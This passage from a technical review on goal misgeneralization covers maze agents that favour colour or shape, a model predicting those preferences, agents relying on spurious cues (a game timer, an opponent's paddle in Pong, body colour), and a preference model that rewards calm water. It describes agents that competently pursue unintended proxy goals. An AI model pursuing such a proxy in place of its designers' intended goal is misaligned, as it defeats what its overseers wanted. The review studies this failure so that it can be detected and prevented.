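A search through so many results will also turn up some patterns by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider Agent-6406's inconsistent preferences almost certainly a statistical artifact. The agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were between 45% and 50%. The clearest outliers differ from the rest by far more than these small margins.

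The seed affects both the initial weights and the training levels, and the experiments don't separate these effects. Shah and colleagues had already listed random initialization as one reason training may produce one rule rather than another that would have scored just as well.

Langosco and colleagues reported that their results were consistent across several seeds. Such consistency can give a misleading picture of what the agents learned, because agents that agree on one test may disagree on the next. On textured backgrounds, most of the 100 agents in the later study also chose the yellow gem over a red line, so they appeared to have learned the same goal. But when only the color of the line was changed, from red to green, the agents split between the gem and the line.

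It is unclear how far this carries over to other agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that real images rarely contain pure colors that appear in only one or two channels. They also suspect their small mazes weren't varied enough for the agents to learn anything general about objects. They expect more complex agents to have a real preference between color and shape, even if these agents didn't.

### Whether the agent broke any rule

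If the agent was meant to collect lines, Langosco and colleagues count its choice of the gem as goal misgeneralization. A critic could object that training never specified what to collect, since every reward the agent received was consistent with both "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing". On this view, the agent learned a rule that fit all of its experience, and it is unclear in what sense it got the goal wrong.

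The usual reply is that the agent should be judged by what its designer intended. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they write down, and the one that best describes the system's behavior. Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the second and the third. A function that rewards lines also applies to a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, even if no such maze occurred in training. An agent that takes the gem has failed under that function.

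The objection would also apply to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues point out that the reward was underspecified there too, since the agent's experience fit "go to the end" as well as "get the coin". If ambiguity in training were enough to rule out a wrong goal, running past the coin wouldn't count as pursuing one, and the term would lose most of its use. Designers are interested in exactly those cases where training fit more than one goal and the agent learned an unwanted one.

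But this reply works only when the designer has an intention that covers the new case. That intention is easy to guess for red doors, because people who ask for a door rarely care about its color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek give the example of a self-driving car in an area where school buses are red instead of yellow, and how the car should treat them is clear. It is much harder to say whether an agent trained on a yellow gem should prefer a yellow star or a red gem. The case of the moved green arrow is also unclear, because a designer might have wanted the agent to find the arrow or to leave the maze.

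When the designer has no view on which object the agent should reach, it seems better to say that the test measures a preference than to call the result a failure. This changes only the label, because the agent still navigates competently and the objects' appearance still determines which one it reaches, regardless of what anyone intended.

Under the channel explanation, a gap in what an agent perceives can look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Suppose the designer wants an agent to collect lines, but the agent relies entirely on the green channel. On a black background, the red line has a value of 0 in that channel, just like the floor around it. The agent goes straight to the yellow gem because the gem is the only object it can detect.

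This still counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues also require that a little tuning would correct the agent. That is probably true here, since the image contains the red line and the agent already knows how to navigate a maze, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't report retraining any agents to check. If training on a few red lines were enough to correct the agent, its designer could describe the fix equally well as improving its vision or as changing its goal.

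## Predicting color and shape preferences from training history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the training target fixed and found that a different random seed could change what an agent later preferred. An experiment from May 2026 varied the target instead. The researchers trained 298 agents, recorded which objects each one went to afterward, and tried to predict those choices from training history alone. Shape usually mattered more than color in their mazes, whereas most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, trained to reach a yellow line, had gone to a yellow gem that matched the line's color but not its shape.

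### Twelve targets and 24 test objects

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid in which each square has a 20 percent chance of being a wall. The program discards any maze with free squares that the agent can't reach, then puts the agent and its target on random free squares. Each square takes up 16 by 16 pixels, so the agent sees a color image of 128 by 128 pixels. The agent uses a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters and is trained with PPO.

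The training targets came in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), giving 12 combinations. Some agents trained on a single target, while others trained on one target and then on another in a second stage. In part of the training, the maze also contained a second object as a distractor.

The tests added one new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of more than eight million test episodes across all agents.

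Color and shape don't affect how the agent moves, so the two objects in a test differ only in appearance and position. But as in the yellow-gem test, an agent that trained with one object in the maze now faces two, so the test changes more than appearance.

### When the agent reaches neither object

In a test episode, the agent reaches the first object, reaches the second, or reaches neither before time runs out. The third outcome helps distinguish lost competence from a wrong goal, because an agent that reaches neither object is no longer navigating competently, at least with those two objects in view.

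The researchers summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system best known from chess rankings. If two objects have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, with a score fixed at 0. Suppose an agent takes a red cross in 60 episodes, a blue ring in 10, and neither in the other 30. The agent takes the cross twice as often as it takes neither object, so the cross scores about 120. It takes the ring only a third as often as it takes neither, so the ring scores about −191.

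The scores were negative on average because agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects. This doesn't necessarily mean they had lost the ability to navigate. For an agent trained only on a red cross, 15 of the 24 test objects share neither the cross's color nor its shape, and 105 of the 276 pairs contain only such objects. In those pairs, the agent may see nothing it has learned to approach. The pairs that include its old target are a better test of competence, since an agent that still reaches a red cross can evidently find its way through a new maze.

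Reaching an object is also imperfect evidence of a preference. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, a few agents ended episodes in about 38 steps when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 steps for random movement. These agents must have searched the maze in a way that didn't depend on recognizing a target. An Elo score counts whichever object they happened to reach as a choice.

Still, the choices were consistent. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding pairs where the two objects were within ten percentage points of each other, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C therefore usually prefers A to C, and it makes sense to speak of how much the agent values each object.

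### Which features carried over

The agents' choices followed shape more than color, but the balance depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colors to red objects of other shapes. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red and only weakly preferred diamonds. Among agents trained in a single stage without a distractor, the cross influenced later choices the most.

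Of the colors, black had the least influence on the agents' choices. The maze walls are also black, so the color does little to distinguish a target, and agents trained on black targets chose by shape instead.

Training an agent on one feature sometimes changed how much it valued another feature that it had never been rewarded for. The researchers call this feature confusion. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found a case they couldn't explain in Agent-1983, which trained on a red line and then went capably to the blue line when given a choice between blue and green lines.

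Agents kept the preferences from their first stage of training when a second stage added new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. To check that this was general, the researchers compared each such agent with agents whose history was the same except that the first target had a different color or shape. Features that appeared only in the first stage scored much higher in the agents trained on them than in the comparison agents.

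The results were different when the two targets shared a feature. An agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did. Training order mattered in these cases, because the cross had less influence when it came second. When the targets shared no features, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

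### Latent policy gradients

The researchers' model, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects with a short calculation. It doesn't simulate the maze or the network. It follows ten numbers, written $w$, that stand for what the agent has learned so far. (These latent variables are unrelated to the latent state of the maze.)

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ with one entry for each of the four colors and six shapes, equal to 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not. The value of an object is

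$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

$S$ is the 10-by-10 saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries set how readily the agent learns to value each feature, and its off-diagonal entries allow training on one feature to affect another. Value is linear in the features, so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of the cross shape.

When the target is the only object in the maze, the modeled agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$, where $v$ is the target's value. With two objects, A and B, the probabilities of reaching A, B and neither are in the ratio $e^{v_A} : e^{v_B} : 1$.

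Training raises a simplified version of the reward:

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad p = \sigma(v)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of reaching the target and $h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is its entropy, which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The constant $\tau$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the value of the target would grow forever.

Gradient ascent means changing $w$ in small steps in the direction that increases $J$ fastest. For an agent training without a distractor, that direction is

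$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\, p\,(1 - p)\, S^T \phi$$

The last factor shows that every step is along the same line, $S^T\phi$. The first factor shrinks to zero when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$, and learning stops there. If training starts from $w_0$ and continues until this point, the final weights are

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T \phi \rVert^2}\, S^T \phi$$

Geometrically, this formula projects the old weights onto the set of weights that give the target a value of $1/\tau$. The numerator is the shortfall, the value the target still lacks when training begins. The same formula gives the weights after a second stage, with the first stage's final weights as the old weights.

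### An example with a strong shape and a weak color

Suppose only two features matter, the target's shape and its color, with $S = \text{diag}(2, 1)$, zero initial weights and $\tau = 0.2$. The target has both features, so $\phi = (1, 1)$ and $S^T\phi = (2, 1)$, whose squared length is 5. The shortfall is $1/0.2 = 5$. The final weights are therefore $(5/5) \times (2, 1) = (2, 1)$.

Multiplying by $S$ gives the value of each feature, so an object that shares only the target's shape is worth 4 and one that shares only its color is worth 1. If the agent reaches either of them, it takes the one with the right shape with probability $\sigma(4 - 1) = \sigma(3)$, or about 0.95. It reaches neither in just under 2 percent of episodes.

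Shape was twice as salient as color but had four times the value, because salience $S$ enters the calculation twice, first when the agent learns and again when it values an object. A moderate difference in salience can therefore produce a strong preference.

In a second stage, the target keeps its color but has a new shape that is as salient as the first. The shared color already gives the new target a value of 1, so the shortfall is 4 instead of 5. The table shows the value of each feature.

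| Feature | After the first target | After both targets | After the second target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shape | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shared color | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Second shape | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

All three effects from the experiment appear in the middle column. The first shape keeps its value, the shared color gains value, and the second shape gains less than it would have without the earlier training. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal presented with the first.

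The middle column also shows how an agent can develop a wrong goal. If this agent must choose between the two shapes, both in unfamiliar colors, it takes the old one with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69. A designer who cared only about the latest target would get a competent agent that usually goes to the previous one. The designer could not have seen this in the second stage, because the old shape never appeared there.

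Distractors change the calculation in a useful way. Suppose a distractor has the target's color but another shape, and the agent currently reaches the target half the time, the distractor 40 percent of the time and neither 10 percent of the time. In the model, the push on a feature that only the target has is proportional to the chance of missing the target, here 0.5. The push on the shared color is proportional to the chance of reaching neither, here 0.1. So the agent learns mainly from the feature that tells the two objects apart. (This assumes, as in the example, that features don't influence each other.)

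### How well the model predicted choices

The researchers fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents: the 55 entries of $S$ that they allowed to differ from zero, the constant $\tau$, and a common starting value for the weights. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698. At that value, an agent trained to the stopping point would reach its own target with probability $\sigma(1/0.698)$, or about 81 percent, so under the model the agents are only moderately reliable even on familiar targets.

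The fitted strength of each feature, which combines the two effects of $S$, was 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The diamond was weaker than both red and blue, which is consistent with the preference for red in the agent trained on a red diamond.

The table compares the model with simpler versions. The numbers measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so lower is better. For the second column, the researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. For the third, they fitted it to agents with one training stage and predicted agents with two.

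| Model | Hidden histories | Two stages predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No influence between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that uses only the last training stage predicts preferences much worse than the full model, so earlier training does affect what an agent pursues. Ignoring the order of the stages makes the predictions only slightly worse. The researchers accept that order explains only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not fully capture it.

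Giving every agent its own score for every object takes 7,152 numbers and lowers the error on the full data to 0.092. The full model uses 57 numbers and has an error of 0.151 on the same data, so it achieves nearly four-fifths of the reduction in error between blind guessing and that limit.

The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. When the researchers excluded episodes that ended at neither object, the figure fell to 79.03%. The second comparison probably includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object, so a few episodes determine which one counts as preferred. The researchers calculated both percentages on data they had also used to fit the model, but the error was only slightly lower for fitted histories (0.151) than for held-out ones (0.153), which suggests that this didn't raise the percentages much.

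### Why earlier agents followed color

The researchers attribute the influence of shape to the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks, citing earlier work on image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. They showed it an object and two others, one similar in shape and one similar in color, and checked which of the two was closer to the first in the network's features. The shape match was closer 68% of the time for pictures from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time for pictures from the web.

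But the agents that followed color in the earlier mazes also had convolutional networks and also trained with PPO, so convolution alone can't explain why one group followed shape and the other followed color.

Experiments on other networks also suggest a preference for color. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), the other study the researchers cite, trained small convolutional networks to name objects by shape or by color. The networks needed fewer examples to learn the color rule. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), the training images showed simple figures whose color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. Three kinds of network, one of them convolutional, relied on color far more than on any other feature.

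Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, offer a reason: the networks they trained favored the feature that was easiest to extract at the start. They measured how easily a simple classifier could read an object's color, shape and texture from the upper layers of an untrained convolutional network. Color was easiest, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images where color and shape both predicted the label, the networks represented color almost perfectly. In one of the two architectures, some layers ended up with less information about shape than they had before training.

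Training data can reverse this order. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) used rewards to train agents in a simulated room. An agent saw a word and had to bump into whichever of two objects matched it. A made-up word such as "dax" always went with a black pencil. When tested on that word, the agent had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight shape words and eight color words tended to choose by color. Only agents that had learned 20 shape words and no color words clearly preferred shape. Hill and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet probably prefer shape because the dataset has many more categories based on shape than on color.

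The agents in the 2026 mazes had no such training to rely on shape. For an agent with one target and no distractor, color and shape predicted the reward equally well, and given the evidence from the other networks, we would have expected it to prefer color. The difference probably comes from details of the two sets of mazes.

| Possible cause | Earlier mazes | 2026 mazes | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
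| Image resolution | 2–3 pixels per square in the largest mazes, about 13 in the simplified ones | 16 pixels per square | The color preference survived the change to larger squares |
| Object design | A line and a gem | Cross, plus, diamond and ring as targets | The 2026 study varied the shapes, and the balance changed |
| Color encoding | Yellow target, visible in two channels | Red and blue, with one channel each, and black | Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied the colors, and choices changed |
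| Background | Textures, plain black or plain gray | One style, with black walls | Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied it within their own mazes |
| Network | A design called IMPALA | A smaller, older design | No direct comparison |

Resolution seems the least likely explanation, because each square had almost as many pixels in the simplified mazes as in the 2026 mazes, and most agents in the simplified mazes still followed color.

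Object design is a better-supported explanation. In the 2026 study, replacing a cross with a diamond was enough to switch the agents' preference from shape to color. If a line is as weak a feature as a diamond, we would expect the earlier agents to follow color. The earlier experiments can't settle this because they used only two shapes and always trained the agents on the line.

Color encoding and background may together affect whether an agent prefers color or shape. On a black floor, an agent that relies on the red channel can't see a blue line. In the 2026 mazes the floor can't be black, because the walls are. If the floor is white, a red cross is dark in the green and blue channels, where white has a value of 255 and red has 0. Blue and black crosses are also dark in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel would see the same dark cross in all three cases and go to it.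 The same arbitrary reliance on one channel could produce a preference for color in one maze and for shape in another.

This last explanation is an inference, and the earlier tests on gray backgrounds don't clearly favor it. A direct test would be to train two sets of agents on a red cross, one with a black floor and one with a white floor, keeping everything else the same. Another would be to apply Hermann and Lampinen's method to the maze networks before training, to see whether shape is unusually easy to read from these images.

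### One seed for each training history

All 298 agents used the same network design and algorithm and the same kind of maze, and none had more than two training stages. The researchers name other algorithms, especially those that learn the value of each action, as a priority for later work. They also suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier targets.

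Each training history also had only one seed. The researchers argue that their many combinations of color and shape partly make up for this, because averaging over several agents trained on crosses smooths out the peculiarities of any one of them. That is reasonable for the broad findings, such as the strength of the cross or the persistence of first-stage preferences, but less so for findings about single agents. For example, the agent that trained on a red diamond might not prefer red with another seed.

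The seed alone could change preferences in the simplified mazes. Ritter and colleagues also found that the strength of the shape preference varied greatly between image classifiers that differed only in seed, even though they classified images almost equally well. Latent policy gradients uses only the training history, so it gives the same prediction for every seed, and some of its remaining error may be seed variation that no such model could predict. Retraining agents on a few of the 298 histories, with 20 seeds each, would show how much of the error this variation explains.

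## Visual cues that predict the right action during training

In the mazes, color marked the object that the agent had to reach. A visual feature can also be useful without marking an object, if it predicts which action will bring reward. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that depend on such features. They call it observational overfitting when an agent does well on its training images but worse on new ones because it relies on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the underlying task.

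### A timer that tracks progress

Their example comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game in which the agent earned reward for moving right. The researchers trained the agent on 47 levels and tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game has little randomness, so the time shown correlates with the agent's position in the level.

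To test whether an agent could play using only the timer, Song and colleagues trained one that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached the training score of 5,000. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are small compared with the remaining gap to 5,000. Most of the drop in reward on new levels must have had other causes, including the unfamiliar terrain.

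The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures. These scroll backward as the character moves forward, so they too indicate progress.

### One task drawn in many ways

To separate the effect of the picture from that of the terrain, Song and colleagues kept one latent task fixed and varied only how it looked. Each level, numbered $\theta$, turns the state $s$ into an observation:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

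The function $f$ draws what matters, such as the character and the monsters, and is the same in every level. The function $g_\theta$ draws the rest and changes from level to level, and $h$ combines the two. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe this as a single decision process with many possible images, which fits this report's definition of an appearance shift.

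Because $g_\theta$ depends on the state, the irrelevant part of the image can contain everything the agent needs, encoded in a way that works only in that level. The videos in the Distracting Control Suite, by contrast, play regardless of what the body is doing, so the agent can't use them to predict the right action.

Song and colleagues mathematically analyzed the simplest case, a one-step linear-quadratic problem. The state $s$ is a list of $n$ random numbers, the agent's action is added to it, and the cost is half the squared length of the result. The best action is $-s$, which brings the cost to zero. The policy is linear, so each number in the action is a weighted sum of the numbers in the observation.

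Suppose $n = 1$ and the agent observes the pair $(s, cs)$, where $c$ is $+1$ in half of all levels and $-1$ in the other half. The agent's action is $w_1 s + w_2 cs$. In a training level with $c = +1$, any two weights that add up to $-1$ give a perfect score, but only $w_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 0$ does so in every level.

Gradient descent won't find that solution if both weights start at zero. In this level the cost depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and they finish at $-\tfrac12$ each. In a new level with $c = -1$, their contributions cancel and the agent does nothing. Its average cost is $\tfrac12$ in such levels and 0 in the others, or $\tfrac14$ overall. From any starting point, the difference between the weights stays the same throughout training, so the agent reaches the right solution only if it starts with the right difference.

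The theorem extends this to $m$ training levels and $p$ irrelevant numbers in each observation. After some simplification, the expected cost over all levels is

$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1 + \frac{mn}{p}\right) + \frac{\psi^2 n^2}{2}\left(\frac{m+2}{m+1} - \frac{m^2 n}{(m+1)p}\right)$$

Here $\psi$ is the standard deviation of the random initial weights. The trained policy has no cost on its training levels, so this whole expression is the generalization gap. The theorem assumes exact gradients, steps small enough for training to converge, and random levels whose irrelevant parts don't overlap, which limits $m$ to $p/n$.

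The first term remains even when all weights start at zero, but it shrinks quickly as levels are added. The second comes from the initial weights, because some combinations of weights have no effect on any training level and so training never corrects them. With $n = 10$, $p = 1000$, $m = 10$ and $\psi = 1$, the first term is about 0.05 and the second is 50, ten times the cost of doing nothing. The second term is proportional to $\psi^2$, so smaller initial weights reduce it.

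This proves that a gap is unavoidable for a linear policy in a one-step problem, but the proof doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. For longer linear problems, Song and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

They also trained convolutional networks on a linear-quadratic task using only the irrelevant part of the image. One standard network could learn 30 levels this way but not 50, and another could learn two but not five. A network can therefore act on the cue alone if there are few enough levels to memorize, but how many it can memorize depends heavily on its design.

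### Targets and triggers

Sonic's timer and the yellow line in the mazes both helped an agent earn reward. The yellow line was a target whose position determined where the agent went, while the timer was a trigger that prompted certain actions, such as a jump, at certain readings. The frame counter that Hüyük and colleagues added to Pong was also a trigger.

A practical way to tell whether the cue is a target or a trigger is to start the agent on each side of it. If the cue is a target, the agent moves right from one side and left from the other and ends up in the same place, whereas a trigger produces the same move from both sides.

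The two kinds of cue tend to produce different failures. If a target moves, a competent agent follows it to the wrong destination. An agent that sees a trigger at the wrong time takes an action that suits a different state, such as jumping where there is no obstacle. A series of such actions usually doesn't achieve any goal.

The link isn't perfect, because a trigger can also select a destination. Suppose an agent learns to go to the left exit when the sky is blue and to the right exit when it is red. If the programmer swaps the colors, the agent will walk competently to the wrong exit, although it never treated the sky as a place to go. Whether the agent stays competent depends on whether the cue selects a single movement or a whole plan.

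### When color predicts the body

In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) tested a color cue in four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each task had two versions of the body, A and B, which differed in details such as the length of a part or the position of a joint. These differences affect the physics, so each version needs to move differently.

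At the start of each training episode, the program selected body A or body B with equal probability. It painted A blue 95% of the time and green otherwise, and did the reverse for B. Color therefore predicted which way of moving would work, though it had no effect on the physics. In one test the researchers reversed the color probabilities, and in another they made both colors equally likely for both bodies. They call such a change a correlation shift.

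This is an appearance shift in the strict sense, since both bodies remain equally common and only the rule for coloring them changes. Unusually, the agent has seen all the test images during training. A green A or a blue B appeared in 5% of training episodes, so unfamiliar images can't explain a failure.

The table gives the average return after the change but before any further training. SVEA is a variant of soft actor-critic that also learns from altered copies of its images, and CMID is the researchers' addition to SVEA.

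| Task | Reversed, SVEA | Reversed, with CMID | No correlation, SVEA | No correlation, with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, swing up | 233 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walker, walk | 461 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Finger, spin | 634 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Hopper, stand | 686 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

The two tests together give a rough estimate of how much SVEA's return depended on color. Bodies appear in their rare colors in 95% of episodes after the reversal and in half of episodes when there is no correlation. If each type of pairing has a fixed average return, SVEA averages about 865 on the walker in its usual colors and 440 in the rare ones. For the cart and pole, the estimates are 525 and 220. The hopper's scores varied too much between seeds for this calculation.

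The correlation also made training harder. Even with the usual pairings, SVEA didn't learn to swing the pole up well, and it did worst with the rare pairings.

The walker seems to have used the color to select a style of movement. A walker with B's joints that moves in the way suited to A is using the wrong skill, but its goal of walking forward is unchanged, and the environment has no other destination. The losses are therefore best described as competence failures, although Dunion and colleagues recorded only returns. The effect persisted in grayscale images, presumably because the blue and the green differed in brightness.

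### How conditional mutual information separates features

Many methods for making agents robust try to give each property of the scene its own feature in the network, so that a change of color changes only the color feature. They usually do this by requiring the features to be statistically independent. But accurate features can't be independent when the properties themselves are correlated. If body A is nearly always blue, for example, accurate features for body and color will be correlated too.

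Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If two bodies are equally likely and color matches the body 95% of the time, color provides about 0.71 of the one bit needed to identify the body. A network can reduce this mutual information to zero only by making at least one of the two features less accurate.

CMID, short for conditional mutual information for disentanglement, uses a weaker requirement. It asks how much $Y$ reveals about $X$ once $Z$ is known:

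$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x, y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all combinations of values, weighted by how often they occur. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated once $Z$ is known, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

The body doesn't change during an episode, so if a feature identified it correctly one step ago, the color adds no new information about the body now. The conditional mutual information is then zero, and both features can stay accurate.

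In theory, $Z$ has to include the whole history of the feature and of the agent's actions, but Dunion and colleagues used only the feature's previous value and the previous action because longer histories slowed learning.

They train the network with a kind of contest, which runs separately for each feature:

1. The program takes a batch of remembered moments and records the feature's previous value and the previous action for each.
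2. For each moment, it finds five others where those two records were similar.
3. It makes artificial examples by keeping the feature itself and swapping in all the other features from one of the similar moments.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the real combinations from the artificial ones.
5. The agent's image encoder learns to produce features for which the discriminator can't tell the difference.

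If swapping the color never produces a suspicious combination, then color reveals nothing further about the feature, and the two are separate.

Adding CMID to SVEA raised returns right after the correlation shifted by an average of 77% over SVEA alone. In the cart-and-pole task, a version that minimized ordinary mutual information did worse than CMID, which supports the choice of conditional mutual information. CMID also helped with colors that never occurred in training. Across 216 colors, its average return was 692, compared with 220 for SVEA.

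The method took 67% more running time on average. It kept working well as the match between body and color grew stronger, but its performance declined at 99%. Some decline is to be expected, because the agent can learn from the reward to prefer the body feature only through episodes in which color and body do not match.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The height of the opponent's paddle is a useful but misleading cue built into the game. The program that controls the opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 0.99 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball.

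Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because their agents choose actions with a decision tree that a person can read. The tree's inputs are a list of objects and the distances between them. In Pong, it chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the paddle was a more reliable cue because the ball flickers.

The opponent's paddle is part of the latent state, unlike a background or a body's color, because its position determines whether the ball comes back. An experimenter can still choose whether to draw it. Delfosse and colleagues made one version of the game in which the opponent was invisible but kept playing, which is an appearance shift, and another in which the opponent stopped moving after it returned the ball, which changes the dynamics.

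Both their agents and ordinary agents with convolutional networks fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the task was still possible without seeing it.

Saliency maps had not revealed this. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that relied on the right cues. This is also a reason to give more weight to Song and colleagues' experiments with the covered scoreboard than to their saliency maps.

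*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows one moment from the game with the hidden opponent in which the agent moves down and misses the ball, in a position where it had previously chosen the right move. The paper also reports that performance drops when the opponent stops moving while the ball approaches the agent.

Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment. The decision tree gives some support for this, because a rule based on the distance between the paddles can steer the agent toward the opponent's height from above or below. The opponent's height therefore counts as a target under the test of starting the agent on either side of it. Hiding the opponent removes the target, so the agent plays like a beginner. Stopping the opponent leaves the target in the wrong place, so the agent should move there and wait while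 the ball goes past.

Neither paper reports the paths of the agents' paddles, so that last step is a prediction. Even if it is correct, the agent may be using the opponent's height only to estimate the ball's. It would then have the right goal but a bad estimate, and it would move the same way as an agent whose goal was to line up the paddles. In either case, the drop to random play when the opponent is hidden is clearly a loss of competence.

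The convolutional agents saw the game in black and white, so recoloring the ball or a paddle could affect them only by changing its brightness. These agents are therefore poorly suited to testing the effect of color itself.

The correlation also caused an error in a very different kind of program. Dillies and colleagues built a tool that searches a game's memory for equations describing how each object moves. In Pong, it matched the opponent's speed directly to the ball's, because that equation was simpler than the actual rule by which the opponent chases the ball. They propose changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the opponent's movement changes as a direct result, which can separate two quantities that almost always change together in normal play.

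### A reward for calm water

So far the reward was correct, and the agent learned a poor way of earning it. The reward can also depend on a misleading cue. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies agents whose reward comes from a model of human preferences. The model trains on pairs of recorded episodes, with the better one labeled, and learns to score each step so that the better episode gets the higher total. A second stage trains an agent to maximize those scores.

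In several of the researchers' tasks, the agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. In a recording where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. The preference model may therefore learn to reward calm water, a mistake the researchers call reward confusion.

The model's predicted preference depends only on the total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the two recordings:

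$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the agent walks to the goal and stands there for ten steps in one recording, and keeps wandering in another. If the water settles as soon as the agent stops, a reward of 1 per step at the goal and a reward of 1 per step of calm water both give totals of 10 and 0. Both rewards therefore predict the same preference, and only a recording in which the agent stops somewhere else can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues made such recordings scarce by limiting low-scoring recordings to at most a tenth of the data.

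In a room with a strip of lava, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five seeds. Their own method, which selects the most informative comparisons and ranks the recordings, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. They attribute the differences mainly to how often the learned reward favored the misleading feature. In a comparison with 25 seeds, 6 runs of the standard method and 2 runs of theirs failed, a difference that could still be due to chance ($p = 0.082$).

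The agent's target here is calm water, a condition rather than a place, which it can bring about by standing still anywhere. Such an agent would be competent at earning its learned reward but useless for reaching the square. The error, however, lies in the preference model, since the agent has only learned to pursue the reward it was given. The training and test environments are also identical in the water tasks. The shift occurs when the agent, pursuing a higher score, does things that were rare in the recordings.

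These agents receive lists of numbers rather than images, so the results are more relevant to misleading cues in general than to vision. One task in the same benchmark is closer to the maze experiments. The agent has to pick up a key, and in training most keys are yellow while most other objects aren't. At test, any object can have any color. The standard method had an average return of 10.6 and the new one 11.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues don't report which objects the agents picked up, so we can't tell from these returns whether any agent had the wrong target and went for yellow objects.

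### A textual analogue

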